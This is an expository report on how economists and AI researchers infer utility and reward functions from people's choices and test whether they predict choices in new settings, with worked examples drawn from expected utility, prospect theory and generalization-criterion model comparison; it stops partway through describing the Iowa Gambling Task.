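# Testing inferred human utility and preference models on tasks they were not fitted to

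## Inferring a utility function, and what a new task tests

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that an observer can describe a person's choices as a search for the highest number. Nobody can see this function directly, so economists, psychologists and decision analysts infer it. They watch a person choose, or ask the person to put a price on something, and work out which numbers would have produced those answers. They then apply the numbers to other situations. For example, an economist may estimate people's attitudes to risk from small bets and use the estimate to forecast which insurance they will buy. Developers of AI systems now fit similar functions to people's judgments of what a system writes or does. In each case, numbers that fit one set of choices may not predict choices of another kind.

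### From one answer to a utility function

Much of the work on this problem uses lotteries, which are lists of prizes with a probability for each, such as a coin toss for 10 dollars or nothing. Expected utility theory says that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. For the coin toss, this is 0.5·v(10) + 0.5·v(0), where v is the person's utility function. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of consistency axioms chooses as if to maximize such an average. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. Once a researcher fixes them, the person's preferences determine all the other values, as Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*.

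The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person values as much as the lottery. If someone values the coin toss at 3 dollars, and its average payout is 5, the shortfall of 2 is the risk premium. Friedman and Sunder (2011), in *Risky Curves*, measure a person's risk aversion by that shortfall. In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from the shape of v. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, v is concave, so the average of the utilities of 0 and 10 is less than the utility of 5. If v is a straight line, the risk premium is zero.

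Infinitely many curves are possible, far too many to choose among on a handful of answers, so researchers usually pick a family of curves with one or two adjustable numbers, the parameters. A common family for gains is the power function

v(z) = z^(1−η) / (1−η), with η below 1.

The parameter η (eta) measures risk aversion. At η = 0 the curve is a straight line, between 0 and 1 it is concave, and below 0 it bends the other way and describes someone who likes to gamble. To find η for the person above, set the utility of 3 dollars equal to the expected utility of the toss. Since v(0) = 0 and the divisor 1−η cancels, this leaves

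3^(1−η) = 0.5 · 10^(1−η), hence 0.3^(1−η) = 0.5, hence 1−η = ln 0.5 / ln 0.3 ≈ 0.58.

So η is about 0.42. It looks like a measurement, to two decimal places.

But the same steps work for other answers. An answer of 1 dollar gives an η of 0.70, 5 dollars gives 0, and 7 dollars gives −0.94. Every amount strictly between 0 and 10 dollars gives exactly one η, which reproduces the answer with no error, even if the person picked the answer at random. Because there is one equation and one unknown, getting an estimate is no evidence that it is right. The estimate's precision also comes more from the formula than from the person. In 1988 the economist Hal Varian worked from single observations and got only bounds on risk aversion, and according to *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) even those required further assumptions, such as that risk aversion rises or that it falls.

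Cumulative prospect theory, a quite different theory that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, can also account for the answer of 3. It values outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and allows for people who distort probabilities. In the form that *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses, a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p, and otherwise a smaller prize z₂, is worth w(p)·v(z₁) + (1−w(p))·v(z₂), where v gives the value of a prize and w distorts the probability.

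Suppose, then, that our person's v is a straight line but that she treats a chance of one half as if it were 0.3. She values the toss at 0.3 × 10 = 3, as before. Replacing the zero with a 5 separates the two accounts. For an even chance of 10 or 5, expected utility with η = 0.42 predicts a certainty equivalent of about 7.32, while the straight line with distorted probabilities predicts 6.50. A careful answer to this question can therefore count against at least one of them. Raising the prize to 100 and keeping the zero would not separate them, because both would predict 30.

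### Fit, left-out choices, and a new kind of choice

The weakest test of an inferred function is its fit to the choices used to infer it. A good fit is harder to get with dozens of answers and one parameter than in the example above, but it is still ambiguous, because a flexible model can fit many different patterns of choices. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports that a three-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory, applied to the average certainty equivalents people reported for 25 lotteries, achieves 95% of the possible improvement over a naive baseline. This could mean that the theory describes attitudes to risk very well, or that it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of answers.

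To test whether a method could have fit almost any data, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, simulate many artificial patterns of answers that satisfy only some basic economic restrictions, and measure how closely the method can approximate them. A method that does well on the artificial patterns rules out little, so its success in predicting real people's answers is less impressive. They find that a two-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory predicts real answers nearly as well as the full version while ruling out substantially more. Two procedures built on large language models also predict the real answers almost equally well, but one of them, an agent that writes and runs code, matches the artificial patterns much better, so its accuracy on the real answers is weaker evidence for it.

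Cross-validation is a stricter test, in which the researcher leaves out some choices, estimates the parameters from the rest, and predicts the ones left out. This catches a model that has merely memorized its data. *A non linear model for the experimental measurement of utility* reports an early experiment close to this design. The experimenters estimated each subject's utilities for seven amounts of money, drew a graph through them, and used it to make predictions for options of similar form that involved many other amounts.

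Cross-validation cannot detect that a regularity is specific to the task. If a man prices every coin toss at three tenths of the top prize because that is his habit with coin tosses, the power function with η = 0.42 will perfectly predict his answers on any number of left-out tosses, but it may still be useless for predicting what he does about his house insurance. Friedman and Sunder make a related point about groups. If the same people do the same task on another day and the spread of estimates is the same, extrapolating the first day's behaviour would have predicted the second day's just as well without a utility function.

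This matters when the task changes. The researcher then keeps the estimated parameters fixed and predicts a different kind of choice, for which there is no past behaviour to copy. For example, parameters fitted to lottery prices might be used to predict choices between insurance plans. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) makes the distinction statistically. In the usual out-of-sample test, the fitting and test data come from the same distribution, while in an out-of-domain test the distribution changes. This report calls a domain a "setting", meaning the kind of choice problem, the people and the circumstances from which the data come. A change of setting may involve only some of these. In the paper's application, the task is always to price two-prize lotteries, but the subjects change, and often the particular lotteries do too. Even this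 changed the ranking of models. Flexible machine-learning methods did slightly better within most groups of subjects, but economic models carried over to new groups more reliably.

Friedman and Sunder compare the hope behind such tests to blood typing. A single test reveals a person's blood type, which can't be inferred from age or sex, and the result predicts how the person will react to a transfusion. An inferred η would deserve the same trust if it predicted behaviour in risky situations unlike the one it was inferred from. After reviewing sixty years of studies, Friedman and Sunder conclude that no utility curve has yet done this.

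### Friedman and Savage's standard

The idea that expected utility theory should be judged by its predictions goes back to two papers by the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, published in 1948 and 1952. They expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance, and replied that people only have to behave as if they did. Starmer's *Friedman's Risky Methodology* (2004) quotes them as saying that the theory's validity depends solely on whether it gives "sufficiently accurate predictions about the class of decisions with which the hypothesis deals", so accurate predictions about other decisions would not validate it.

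They also described a test. Moscati works through it with numbers, setting the utility of $500 at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1.

1. A man is indifferent between $600 for sure and a gamble with a 40% chance of $500 and a 60% chance of $1,000. His utility for $600 must be 0.6.
2. He is also indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 20% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise. Then 1 = 0.2 × u($10,000), and his utility for $10,000 must be 5.
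3. Now offer him a 12% chance of $10,000, with $500 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, the same as that of $600 for sure, so he should be indifferent between those two as well.

The first two answers fix the utilities, so the third answer may be inconsistent with them. If it is, Friedman and Savage wrote, the man's choices contradict the theory.

A single choice that contradicts a utility function's prediction is weak evidence against the function, because people are inconsistent. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone pointed out in the 1920s that a person who compares the same two things repeatedly will sometimes change their answer. Researchers therefore add a choice rule, an assumption about how utilities translate into probabilities of choosing. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) uses a common one, the logistic rule, in which the probability of choosing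 option B over option A is σ((V(B) − V(A))/T). Here V is the value of an option, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and T sets how erratic the person's choices are. The probability is one half when the two values are equal and approaches 1 as B's value rises above A's, more quickly if T is small. Predictions therefore depend on the choice rule as well as on the utilities.

Friedman and Savage's three-step test also stays within one kind of task, choosing between sure sums and gambles. They were interested in market decisions, above all insurance and gambling, but for those the 1948 paper made a weaker check. It proposed a utility curve with both concave and convex stretches and showed that such a curve agrees with known facts, including that the same person may buy insurance and also gamble. Because they already knew these facts when they proposed the curve, the agreement is a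 fit, and by their own standard they still had to make predictions.

In their 1952 paper, Friedman and Savage tried to make up for the shortage of direct evidence by appealing to the axioms behind expected utility. They argued that readers would find the axioms appealing and would not deliberately violate them, which is some reason to think that people tend to avoid flagrant violations. Starmer objects that people can accept a principle without acting on it, so the argument also needs the premise that people rarely act against principles they accept. His best counterexample is Savage, who accepted the axioms but made choices that violated them.

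### Predicting a person and deciding for one

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that are easiest to understand as draws from 100 tickets, with prizes in thousands of dollars.

| Gamble | 10 tickets | 1 ticket | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 2,500 | 0 | 500 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| D | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no utility function is consistent with both preferences. A and B pay the same on the last 89 tickets, and so do C and D, so under expected utility those tickets drop out of each comparison. Both comparisons then reduce to the same choice between 500 on all eleven remaining tickets and 2,500 on ten of them with nothing on the other. Savage also chose A and D at first, but after thinking it over he decided that he had made an error and switched from D to C.

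Which of his answers should an inferred utility function match? That depends on what it is for. Someone who wants to forecast what Savage will do when he meets such a problem unprepared needs the first answers, and expected utility is bound to get one of them wrong. Someone who has to choose on Savage's behalf has good reason to go by the second, because he endorsed them after reflection. A model that faithfully reproduced his slip would be the better forecaster and the worse agent. (Allais himself drew the opposite moral, that the axiom is at fault and the common choices are not. An agent acting for somebody who sided with Allais should presumably choose A and D.)

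The effect of wording shows even more clearly how predicting people's choices differs from choosing for them. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described an outbreak that would kill 600 people. When they said a programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of subjects preferred it to a one-third chance of saving everybody. When they said instead that 400 would die under the same programme, 22% preferred it. A forecaster can treat the wording as another factor and predict each group's response correctly. But an agent who must pick a programme for these people needs a single ranking of the two, which accurate predictions of both responses do not provide.

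Advisers have another reason for caution. Von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their scale had any normative significance, as *Expected utility* (2002) points out, and Savage warned against confusing it with the older idea of utility in riskless situations. An η of 0.42 summarizes how someone prices a coin toss, but it does not show that the tenth dollar does her less good than the first. An adviser who wants to draw that conclusion needs a separate argument. Good prediction is enough for a forecaster, but it is at most part of what matters when deciding on another person's behalf, along with whether she would stand by the choices and how much a mistake would harm her.

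Reward models combine the two uses. A reward model is fitted to human judgments and scores an AI system's outputs or actions. Typically, people compare two responses to the same request and say which is better, and the developers fit the model, often with the logistic choice rule above, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher score. At this stage, the model predicts what the judges would say. The developers then train the AI system to produce responses that score highly, using the model's scores in place of human judgments on far more responses than the judges could read. This training also changes the responses, and the better it works, the further they can move from the ones people compared. A reward model that did well on left-out comparisons from the original collection has therefore passed only cross-validation, not a test on the changed responses.

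## When theory permits carrying a utility function to another setting

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from a fixed set of prizes and a person's preferences among all lotteries over them. It assumes four things about those preferences. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If she likes lottery A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B (continuity). Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change her preference between them (independence).

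The utility function that the theorem derives from such preferences is unique except for its scale and origin. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. Multiplying these utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, which represent her preferences equally well. Utilities of 1, 2 and 5 would not, because they put Bangkok only a quarter of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

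The spacing between utilities can change the choice even when the order of the outcomes stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. Suppose walking dry and unencumbered has utility 10, carrying an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4, and taking it 4.

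Under the theorem, an observer who knows the utilities of a set of prizes can predict choices among new lotteries over the same prizes, as in Friedman and Savage's three-step test. Other kinds of transfer require additional assumptions.

### What has to hold outside the original lotteries

Suppose an economist measures a woman's utility for money from her choices among money lotteries, and her utility for holidays from her choices among holiday lotteries. Each function has its own zero and unit. He can link them by asking her which sum of money is as good as each holiday. But the link lets him predict her choices among holiday lotteries from her choices among money lotteries only if replacing a holiday with the sum she finds equally good never changes the value of a lottery to her. Independence implies this if it holds for lotteries whose prizes can include both money and holidays. She could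 satisfy independence for money lotteries and for holiday lotteries separately without satisfying it for lotteries that mix the two.

The economist also needs a formula that holds for amounts he never asked about. The person in the earlier example values a coin toss for 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. The power function fits this answer with η = 0.42. An exponential function, v(z) = −e^(−rz), fits it just as well with r = 0.18, so the answer gives no reason to prefer either function. For a toss for 100 dollars or nothing, however, the power function predicts a certainty equivalent of 30 dollars and the exponential function predicts 3.85 dollars.

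The estimate also depends on what the person thinks she is choosing between. The figure of 0.42 assumes that she looks only at the prize. If she instead adds each prize to savings of $20,000 and applies a power function to the total, the same answer of $3 requires an η of about 3,600. Someone with that η would refuse a 50-50 bet between losing $4 and winning any sum, however large. An estimate of η is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the function applies to, and a forecaster who moves the number from a laboratory model of prizes to a savings model of total wealth changes its meaning.

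### Prizes that are equally good but not interchangeable

*Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu, 2026) describes a person whose preferences seem reasonable but violate interchangeability. He is indifferent between $3,000 and a holiday in Rome, between $2,950 and New York, and between $2,800 and Barcelona. He is risk neutral over money, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900 to him. Expected utility then implies that an even chance of Rome or Barcelona is also worth $2,900, and that he should prefer a certain trip to New York. However, he prefers the lottery, explaining that he tolerates risk better when the uncertainty is about which city he will visit.

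He treats mountain holidays differently. He values the Rockies at $3,000, the Alps at $2,800, and an even chance of either at $2,900, which is the average of the two, as with money. An economist who sorted his prizes into "money" and "travel" would therefore have put mountain holidays in the wrong group.

To accommodate him, Dillenberger and Lu divide the prizes into groups D₁, D₂ and so on. They call these groups domains, though the word refers here only to prizes. The value of a lottery p is

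V(p) = Σᵢ p(Dᵢ) · φᵢ⁻¹( Σₓ qᵢ(x) · φᵢ(u(x)) ).

Here u(x) is the utility of getting prize x for sure, p(Dᵢ) is the chance that the prize comes from group i, and qᵢ(x) is the chance of x given that it does. Each group has its own increasing curve φᵢ, whose curvature represents the person's attitude to risk within that group. The inner sum is an ordinary expected utility. The inverse curve φᵢ⁻¹ converts it back to the common scale u, and the outer sum averages the results across groups, weighted by the groups' probabilities.

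In the example, let $2,800 have utility 0, $2,950 utility 3/4 and $3,000 utility 1. For money and mountains, φ₁(t) = t, so an even chance of the Rockies or the Alps has a value of 1/2, which corresponds to $2,900. For cities, φ₂(t) = t⁴. An even chance of Rome or Barcelona has an inner sum of 1/2, so its value is the fourth root of 1/2, about 0.84. This is more than New York's 0.75 and corresponds to about $2,968.

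Switching to one of the better-known alternatives to expected utility would not have helped. Many of them, including natural extensions of theories with distorted probabilities, retain a weak form of independence, under which two prizes that are equally good when received for certain are also equally good as parts of any otherwise identical lottery. Dillenberger and Lu prove that this condition alone rules out the city lover's preferences.

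The groups are subjective, so the analyst must infer them from choices. Dillenberger and Lu propose a test of whether two prizes x and y are "related". It takes two lotteries that the person finds equally good, both over x, y and a third prize z, and mixes each with z in the same proportion. If the person also finds the mixtures equally good, for every z, every such pair of lotteries and every proportion, then x and y are related. Each comparison involves at most three prizes.

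Rome and $3,000 are equally good when certain, but not when each is mixed half and half with Barcelona. An even chance of Rome or Barcelona is worth $2,968, while an even chance of $3,000 or Barcelona is worth $2,900. The second lottery combines prizes from different groups, so its utility is the plain average of 1 and 0. The Rockies and $3,000 remain equally good after the same mixture. Neither shares a group with Barcelona, so both lotteries are worth $2,900.

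Theorem 1 of the paper states that, in a regular representation, two prizes are related exactly when they belong to the same group. If x, y and z are all in one group, expected utility holds among them and the mixtures stay equal. If z is outside the group that contains x and y, adding more of it doesn't change the relative odds of x and y, and the formula averages in the value of z. Conversely, if two prizes from different groups are related, both groups' curves must consist of straight segments, with any kinks at the utilities of those two prizes. Regularity excludes these cases, in which the same preferences fit more than one grouping. A representation is regular if every curve is smooth and at most one is a straight line.

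This gives a behavioural criterion for when a measure of risk aversion may be carried over. An analyst who has estimated risk aversion from health-insurance choices can use the estimate to predict investments if the relevant outcomes of both are related, because one curve then governs both. Otherwise, risk aversion for investments needs its own estimate. A correlation between people's risk aversion in the two contexts is not enough to show whether the estimate carries over, since it mixes attitudes to risk with differences in how much people value the outcomes.

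The criterion is hard to apply. The analyst must describe outcomes in enough detail to distinguish the two contexts. If the list of prizes contains only "lose $500", losing $500 to a hospital bill and losing it to a fall in share prices count as the same prize, and no test can separate them. The test also requires choices among lotteries that mix prizes from both contexts, which people seldom face outside a laboratory. Because the criterion requires indifference to hold in every mixture, a finite number of choices can refute relatedness but cannot establish it, even if people never answer erratically.

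The theory also covers only finitely many prizes, so extending a curve to larger sums still depends on a formula. It assumes expected utility within each group, which the common pair of choices in Allais's problem violates. Dillenberger and Lu also cite a 2024 experiment by Toussaert on holidays, in which some people preferred destination A to destination B but preferred an even chance of either to A for sure. Whether the destinations are in one group or two, the basic model puts the lottery's value between theirs, so it cannot account for this preference. The paper reports no experiment that sorts anyone's prizes with the relatedness test. For now, it specifies what evidence would justify a transfer, and findings such as the instability of risk aversion across lines of insurance are a reason to ask for that evidence.

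### Small bets, large bets and wealth

Carrying a utility function from small stakes to large ones can produce absurd predictions, even when money is the only prize. The economist Matthew Rabin proved this in 2000, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If someone would do so at every level of wealth, and she maximizes the expected utility of her total wealth with a concave utility function, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, even a billion dollars.

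The argument depends only on the refusals and the shape of the curve. Let C be the utility she loses if her wealth falls by $100 from a starting level of w.

1. She refuses the bet at w, so the next $110 above w can add at most C.
2. The curve is concave, so the upper $100 of those $110 carry at most 10/11 of their utility. Losing $100 from w + 110 therefore costs her at most (10/11)C. She refuses the bet there too, so the following $110 add at most (10/11)C.
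3. The same step applies again and again, and each new $110 has a ceiling 10/11 as high as the one before. The ceilings add up to C(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11C. No gain, however large, is worth more than that.
4. Now go down from w. The first $200 of losses cost at least 2C, because on a concave curve the second $100 hurts at least as much as the first.
5. At w − 200 she still refuses the bet, so losing $100 there costs at least what gaining $110 would add. Those $110 lie on a steeper part of the curve than the $100 just below w, so they are worth at least 1.1C. The second $200 of losses therefore cost at least 2 × 1.1C, the third at least 2 × 1.21C, and so on.
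6. A loss of $1,000 contains five such steps and costs at least 2C(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2C. This exceeds 11C, so she refuses.

A 10% difference is unremarkable in a single bet, but if it recurs every couple of hundred dollars, it compounds and the value of extra money falls geometrically. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, instead use the slope of the utility curve, in steps of $210, and get the slightly weaker result that she must refuse any even bet that risks $1,680.

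They also object to the conclusion that many economists drew from it, that expected utility theory is implausible. The axioms do not specify what the prizes are. The prizes may be levels of total wealth or income, meaning gains and losses measured from the person's current wealth. If utility applies to income, her refusals at different wealth levels give the same information about her utility function, so the argument cannot use them to move from w to w + 110 or w − 200.

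Cox and Sadiraj give a concave function of this kind: 0.9y + 0.1 when the change y is below 1, and y^0.9 when it is 1 or more. Someone with this function needs a gain of at least $149 to accept an even chance of losing $100, so she refuses the $110 at every level of wealth. Yet she will risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412. By the same formula, she will risk $1,000 for about $1,920, which is cautious but hardly absurd. Since this function is curved too, Rabin's theorem is evidence against combining steady caution about small bets with a concave function of total wealth, not against curvature itself.

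Utility of income relies on a reference point, as prospect theory does, so whether it still counts as expected utility is debatable. A function of income alone also implies that a person would make the same choices whether she was rich or poor, so it cannot predict how a change in wealth affects her choices. Cox and Sadiraj therefore propose a function of both starting wealth and income, which can avoid the absurd result but requires the analyst to estimate one more relationship.

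A reference point does not protect a theory from every argument of this type. Cox and Sadiraj show that another pattern of caution, involving only gains, would have absurd large-stakes implications for any theory that applies a concave function to positive payoffs, including cumulative prospect theory. They leave open whether people choose that way. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) extends Rabin's reasoning to general alternatives to expected utility. An analyst who replaces expected utility still has to check what the new model implies at the stakes that matter.

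### Two models with the same demand curve

A transfer can also go wrong when the stakes and the prizes barely change. In *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018) construct a case in which the analyst has unusually good data. Every household faces a 5% chance of losing $10,000. The analyst knows exactly what share of households buys full insurance at each price: everybody at $1,000, half at $1,500 and nobody at $2,000. A regulator proposes that all policies carry a $2,500 deductible, which the household pays after a loss. The analyst must predict how many households will buy the new policy.

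The demand for full insurance cannot answer this without a model of why households buy. One candidate is expected utility with the exponential function, in which households differ in their risk aversion r. A household's highest acceptable price z for full insurance then satisfies

e^(rz) = 0.05 · e^(10,000r) + 0.95.

The other candidate model uses the same function but assumes that households treat the 5% chance as if it were 10%. Each model can reproduce the whole demand curve exactly with its own distribution of r across households, so fit gives no reason to prefer either one.

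Expected utility and the model with distorted probabilities make different predictions about the policy with a deductible. Under the equations of Barseghyan and colleagues, if a household would pay up to $1,500 for full insurance, expected utility predicts that it would pay up to about $1,337 for the policy with a deductible, and the distortion model predicts about $1,224. At a price of $1,300, expected utility predicts that about 54% of households will buy, and the distortion model predicts 42%.

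The gap arises because expected utility has to attribute all of a household's willingness to pay above the average loss of $500 to curvature. With a strongly curved function, the household cares mostly about avoiding the worst outcome, and the policy with a deductible still covers most of that loss. In the distortion model, part of the willingness to pay comes from an exaggerated chance of loss, so the model needs less curvature and the household minds the uncovered $2,500 more. Neither prediction extrapolates far, because the households, the hazard and the currency are the same as before.

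Observing households' choices of policies with deductibles would settle which forecast is better, but not what is good for the households. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that if households overweight the loss because they misjudge its probability, the analyst must decide whether to assess their welfare by their mistaken beliefs or by the actual odds. To decide, she needs to know which part of their behaviour expresses what they want and which part is error.

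### Preferences and the way a person decides

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from the way they act on them. The paper takes its terms from AI research on how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. A reward function scores each action in each situation, as a utility function scores outcomes. A policy is a complete account of what the person does in every situation. A planner is the person's way of turning a reward function into actions, including all biases and mistakes.

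Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows an agent's policy perfectly but sees nothing else, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced that policy. They first prove that every reward function belongs to some such pair, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

For example, if a man insures his house every year, four different accounts can fit everything he does. He may want security and plan well. He may want nothing in particular and act from fixed habit. He may want to perform exactly the actions he performs. Or he may hate security, and his planning may reliably lead him to choose what he likes least.

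Choosing the simplest account does little to identify the man's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward function that fit the man's behaviour contain enough information to compute his policy. A few more lines of code can then turn that policy into the account from habit, or the account in which he wants exactly what he does. These degenerate accounts are therefore about as short as any account can be. The account with everything reversed is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so simplicity can hardly distinguish the man's preferences from their exact opposite.

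Some of this depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the sensible account the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the proof to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible account is markedly longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and those details take up space in any program. For example, they mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The exact reversal does not depend on the conjecture.

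Tests on new tasks are still useful despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy and has nothing left to predict, but a real analyst has seen only some choices, and new ones can eliminate explanations that fitted the old. Offering insurance with a deductible, for example, would eliminate one of the two models above. An explanation that merely lists past actions makes no forecast for a kind of choice that nobody has recorded. However, no task can distinguish a man who maximizes v from a man who minimizes −v, because they always choose identically. A forecaster does not need to know which of them he is dealing with, but an agent that maximized −v, the reward function attributed to the second man, would give him what he has always avoided.

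To exclude such readings, the analyst has to add assumptions about what people want or what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, and observation cannot supply them. An analyst who uses the logistic choice rule to infer preferences makes one such assumption, that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong, since many human errors are systematic, and hope to find a weaker assumption that still suffices. They take people's frequent agreement about one another's mistakes as a sign that humans already share normative assumptions.

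An analyst could ask people which of their own choices were mistakes. This would have worked with Savage, who named his, but it works less well in general. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of Allais's problem by Slovic and Tversky, in which people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An analyst who relies on such judgments has to decide whether to collect them before or after people hear the argument.

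## Designing the test: fit on one set of tasks, predict another

An analyst can test any fitted model of people's preferences and errors by checking its predictions against choices that were not used to fit it. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, call their procedure for doing this the generalization criterion. The researcher estimates each model's parameters from one experimental design, then uses them unchanged to predict the results of a different design. The idea goes back to a 1951 paper by Mosier that also gave the first clear account of cross-validation, which attracted much more attention.

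### The six steps

1. Divide the experimental conditions into a calibration design, for fitting, and a generalization design, for testing. The calibration design has to yield precise estimates, and the generalization design has to include conditions for which the models make different predictions.
2. Estimate each model's parameters from the calibration data by minimizing some measure of the gap between predictions and results.
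3. Check the standard errors of the estimates. If they are too large, go back to step 1.
4. Keep the estimates fixed and compute each model's predictions for the generalization design. If the predictions are too similar, go back to step 1.
5. Measure the gap between each model's predictions and what people did in the generalization design.
6. Select the model with the smallest gap.

For two models a and b, step 6 depends on the sign of

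g = D[Q_a(X₂, θ_a), S₂] − D[Q_b(X₂, θ_b), S₂].

X₂ is the generalization design, and S₂ is the set of results observed in it. θ_a and θ_b are the estimates for models a and b from the calibration design. Q is a model's predictions, and D measures the gap between those predictions and the observed results, for example by the sum of squared errors. If g is positive, model a has the larger error and the researcher selects model b.

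In the earlier coin-toss example, expected utility predicted a certainty equivalent of 7.32 dollars for an even chance of 10 or 5 dollars, and the distorted-probability model predicted 6.50 dollars. If the person answers 6.80, the squared errors are 0.27 and 0.09, so g is 0.18 and the researcher selects the distorted-probability model. A toss for 100 dollars or nothing would have failed step 4, because both models predict 30 dollars.

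### Why more data do not expose an over-flexible model

Cross-validation penalizes over-flexible models only when the sample is small. Larger samples have less chance variation for these models to fit. Because the fitting and test data come from the same conditions, their choice proportions both approach those of the population, and each model's test error is nearly the same as its fitting error. If the more flexible model fits better, it will almost certainly do better in the test too.

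The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common score for comparing models, has the same limitation. It adds two points per parameter to a measure of misfit called G², which is twice the difference between two models' log likelihoods. A model's log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it gave to people's choices. Suppose four extra parameters raise the log likelihood by an average of 0.001 per choice. G² then falls by 2 points with 1,000 choices and by 200 with 100,000, but the penalty for the extra parameters is 8 points in both cases.

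The improvement may be genuine. The flexible model may be the right one for someone who only wants to forecast more choices in the same conditions, so Busemeyer and Wang regard cross-validation and their own method as complementary. But the extra parameters may have shaped the model's curve to suit the experiment's conditions, with nothing to keep it reasonable in others. The population's choice proportions are different in a new design, so the test error need not approach the fitting error, however many people take part.

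Busemeyer and Wang demonstrate this with choices between two risky actions. Each action brings a gain in one state of the world and a loss in the other, and the conditions differ in the payoffs and the probabilities of the states. They took the design from a 1993 experiment with college students, and used its 17 conditions with small to medium payoffs for fitting and its 12 with large payoffs for testing. They simulated the choices, 2,000 per condition, so that they would know the true model, and repeated the exercise 55 times.

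In the model that generated the choices, the log odds of choosing action A are proportional to d/v, where d is the difference between the two actions' expected utilities and v is the variance of the utility difference across the two states. When v is large, people find it harder to tell which action is better, and their choices become more erratic.

Busemeyer and Wang then fitted three other models. Two leave out the variance. One of these is simple, with one parameter, and the other is flexible, with four parameters for the utility function and two for distorting probabilities. The third includes the variance but has the wrong utility function, a straight line. The table gives the average scores relative to the generating model, and lower scores are better.

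| Model | Free parameters | AIC, fitting conditions | G², new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no variance | 1 | 840.8 | 6,420 |
| Flexible, no variance | 6 | 44.8 | 74,216 |
| Straight-line utility, with variance | 2 | 176.8 | 272 |

The flexible model had the best AIC of the three and by far the worst score on the new conditions. The size of the payoffs helps to explain why. If utility is linear, multiplying every payoff by ten increases d tenfold and v a hundredfold. For a condition in which people originally chose A 60% of the time, a model whose log odds depend only on d now predicts that they will choose A 98% of the time, while one that uses d/v predicts 51%. With six parameters to adjust, the flexible model could roughly approximate the effect of the variance at small and medium payoffs, but not at large ones.

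Busemeyer and Wang generated the data from a model that shares the winning model's key term, so the simulation is evidence that the method can find a correct principle, but not that people's choices depend on the variance. The winning model had the wrong utility function and won because of its choice rule, so winning this kind of test doesn't establish that a model's inferred utilities are correct.

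### Eight learning models and two card games

*Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2008) applied the criterion to real people, who played the Iowa Gambling Task and the Soochow Gambling Task. Psychologists use the Iowa task to study poor decision-making in clinical populations. A player draws cards, typically 100, from four decks whose payoffs she learns by experience. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) describes the traditional payoffs. Decks A and B pay 100 dollars of play money per card, but their losses leave the player 250 dollars down after ten cards. Decks C and D pay only 50 dollars per card, but their smaller losses leave her 250 dollars ahead. Deck B has a single loss of 1,250 dollars in every ten cards, while A spreads the same total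 over five losses.

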